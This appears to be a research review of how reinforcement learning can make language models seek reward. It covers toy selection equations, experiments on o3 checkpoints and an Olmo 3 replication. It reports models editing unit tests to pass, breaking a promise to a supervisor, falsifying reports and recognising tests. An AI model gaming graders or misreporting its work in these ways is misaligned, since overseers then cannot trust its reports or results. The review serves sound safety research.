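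The Beam team fitted the learning constant to one run and compared predicted with actual reward gains across 318 post-training runs. Starting frequency and advantage together predicted the changes better than starting frequency alone, and some behaviours became much more or less common during training. This is useful evidence that selection works on behaviours that the reward function can detect. We can learn little from it about two motives that lead to the same behaviour, because the grader gives both the same score.

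### Why varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* asks when reasoning about reward should come to dominate. Its toy model divides responses into those that reason about reward and those that use a local skill, meaning a method that works for one kind of task. Selection makes the more successful kind commoner, and each kind also gets better with practice. Let p be the share of reward-seeking responses, and let s_R and s_L be the success rates of the two kinds. A simple set of equations with these features is

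dp/dt = p(1 − p)(s_R − s_L)

ds_R/dt = a_R p s_R(1 − s_R)

ds_L/dt = a_L(1 − p) s_L(1 − s_L).

The first line is the covariance rule. The constants a_R and a_L are the learnabilities of the two skills, meaning how fast each improves with use. Reward-seeking can win because it starts out more successful, or because it improves fast enough to overtake the local skill.

The equations have an exact solution if reward-seeking responses always succeed, so that s_R = 1. Dividing the first line by the third gives

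dp/ds_L = p/(a_L s_L),

which means that p grows in proportion to s_L^(1/a_L). Suppose one response in a thousand is reward-seeking at the start and the local skill succeeds 10% of the time. With a_L = 1, perfecting the local skill multiplies its success rate by 10, so reward-seeking also grows tenfold and ends at 1%. With a_L = 0.5, it grows a hundredfold and ends at 10%. If a_L is below one third, reward-seeking takes over completely before the local skill can catch up. A model may therefore end up with very little reward-seeking even though reward-seeking always earned at least as much as the alternative.

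Training on several environments changes the result because what the model learns in one can carry over to the others. Suppose reward-seeking carries over at half strength and local skills at one twentieth. With N environments, reward-seeking spreads 1 + 0.5(N − 1) times as fast as in a single environment, and local skills improve 1 + 0.05(N − 1) times as fast. The table continues the example with a_L = 1.

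| Number of environments | Final share of reward-seeking |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 2 | 2.7% |
| 5 | 32% |
| 6 | 63% |
| 7 or more | 100% |

*Physics of RL* reaches the same qualitative conclusion with a richer model. In simulations with varying similarity between environments, reward-seeking increased as the environments became more diverse, provided that reward-seeking gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as local skills. The post also reports a scaling law in which the rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more environments it needs to dominate. This relation is nearly a straight line on a log-log plot.

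The scaling law depends on details of the model. In the simplified version above, a starting share of one in ten thousand requires 11 environments and one in a million requires 26, but below one in ten billion no number is enough, so the relation is not a straight line. Diversity also makes no difference in that version if local skills transfer as well as reward-seeking does. The prediction therefore depends mainly on an assumption about transfer, which researchers would have to measure in language models.

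Commenters on the post argued that some skills, such as arithmetic, transfer widely but have nothing to do with reward, so training on varied tasks might strengthen those skills instead of reward-seeking. They also argued that reasoning about the grader takes effort, and that if it mostly relies on the same local skills, the model may do better to improve those skills directly. The post leaves out any benefit that reward-seeking responses get from improvements in local skill, and that benefit would make reward-seeking easier to learn. The post proposes giving small language models a known skill gap and checking whether training follows the predicted curves.

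### Shared weights and Trait Selection Decomposition

The covariance rule assumes that training can change each response's probability separately. In a network, a trait can spread without ever being correlated with reward. Suppose half the responses to a prompt are correct, and half of both the correct and the incorrect responses mention the grader. Training can change only one weight, w, which adds w to the logit of every correct response and w/2 to the logit of every response that mentions the grader. Raising w from 0 to 2 increases the share of correct responses from 50% to 88%. It also increases the share that mention the grader from 50% to 73%, although those responses are never more likely to be correct than the others. The general misalignment that spread from bad medical advice may be an effect of this kind.

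The general formula follows from the chain rule. If u(y) is the gradient of log π(y) with respect to the weights, plain gradient ascent changes a trait's frequency at the rate

df/dt = Cov(z, u) · Cov(r, u).

Training strengthens a trait when the direction in weight space that makes the trait more common overlaps with the direction that increases reward. When there are many environments, each contributes its own reward direction, so in principle one could work out which environments are responsible for a trait.

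Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for quantifying the training pressures that make traits more or less common. The aim is to identify which pressures in real training strengthen misaligned traits, so that developers can address the cause and not just the symptoms.

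Apollo Research reports that tests across several reinforcement-learning pipelines and models confirmed the framework, which is stronger evidence than a toy model provides. Still, explaining a change in a trait is easier than forecasting one. The pressures on a trait depend on the current policy and can change sign during a run, so measurements at the start may not predict the trait at the end. An accurate decomposition also doesn't establish that reward-seeking transfers as widely as the toy model's prediction about diversity requires.

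The framework may also help developers judge remedies. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, recommends asking whether a change to training targets a model's actions or the motives behind them, and warns that the effects of targeting motives are currently hard to predict.

### Measuring reward-seeking during o3's training

A reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically as long as the grader and the developers want the same thing. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed what models believed about the grader and measured whether the models' behaviour changed to match. They fine-tuned two copies of a model, each on a different set of invented documents, such as news articles and company memos. In one set, the grader prefers single quotation marks in code and users prefer double ones, while in the other the preferences are reversed. The difference between the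 two copies' use of single quotation marks shows whose preference has more influence. The documents describe what the grader and others want but not how an AI behaves, so the model has no behaviour to imitate.

The experiment had to set two authorities against each other. In early tests with documents about only one authority, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a coding style that EU law supposedly required, because it inferred that the leadership would want to comply. A model whose goal was to please users could adopt the grader's preferences for a similar reason.

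Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, which they had each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method identified the right authority in most tests. The exception was the model trained to please users, which seemed to favour the grader slightly on three of four sets of tasks. They think this model had not learned its preference well. The failure makes it risky to conclude much from the size of any single gap, but it matters less for comparisons between stages of the same training run.

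The main experiment used four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. The 36 models fine-tuned from each checkpoint covered three coding styles, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference, and were tested on 14 sets of coding tasks. The grader's influence relative to users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law increased from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, while the gaps between the other authorities changed much less. Those gaps should also have grown if later checkpoints had simply absorbed the documents better. The increase in the grader's influence was clear on short Python problems and on tasks that involved a promise, but weaker and less certain on two other sets.

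Another test, on honesty, required the model to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool and then complete a task that was impossible without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise, with about 300 samples for each figure.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from about 0.7 to 4.2 on a log-odds scale. The late checkpoint was already breaking its promise at close to the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the documents did not teach it to lie. It became mostly honest when it believed that the grader rewards honesty, but believing that OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty had little effect. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report.

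This is the best available evidence that reward-seeking can grow during the training of a large model, because it comes from a real production run and changes beliefs experimentally. But it is one run of one model. Identical starts can diverge so far in the simulations that several runs would be needed to show that the recipe reliably has this effect. Another measure changed little between the early and late checkpoints, which both reasoned openly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues consider such transcripts unreliable, partly because a model may recognise the test and choose the answer that looks best.

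The experiment also doesn't show why reward-seeking grew. It might have earned more reward than other motives, been more common at the start, or spread through shared weights. In an Anthropic result that the paper cites, Claude Fable 5's reward fell when researchers suppressed its internal representation of the grader during training. Representing the grader therefore helped that model earn reward, so selection should have favoured doing so.

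Training that rewarded cheating had a larger effect. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks in which they learned to pass unit tests by editing the tests. When the choice was between two ways of writing loops, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that had learned to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, the shift was 2 points in the original and 15 in the version that had learned to cheat. The documents never mentioned cheating, so the models seem to have learned something broader than a few tricks. But on tasks the models couldn't solve, editing the tests earned more reward than honest work, so the two behaviours were not equally rewarded.

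### The attempted replication on Olmo 3

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the same method to try to repeat the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The later checkpoint did not favour the grader's preferences more than the earlier one. The code, training documents and test outputs are public, so others can check this result, unlike the o3 result.

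The result counts against the idea that any reinforcement learning of this kind makes a model seek reward, but it counts less against the o3 finding because the models and training tasks were different. Also, if reward-seeking is initially rare, in the toy models it could stay rare throughout one run and take over in another. Højmark and colleagues needed many attempts to find documents and settings that worked, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model does not seek reward or that the method has failed. The replication was a course project, so it probably had less room for such adjustments.

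Reinforcement learning did affect a related behaviour in the Olmo family. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* measured how often models say that they are being tested. The rate was about 1% in pretraining, rose substantially during supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply during DPO and rose again during reinforcement learning. About three more weeks of reinforcement learning roughly doubled it. A model needs some awareness of graders before it can seek their approval, though it can recognise a test without wanting to please the grader. To help interpret the null result, one could train a version of Olmo to please its grader and check whether the same documents reveal this tendency.
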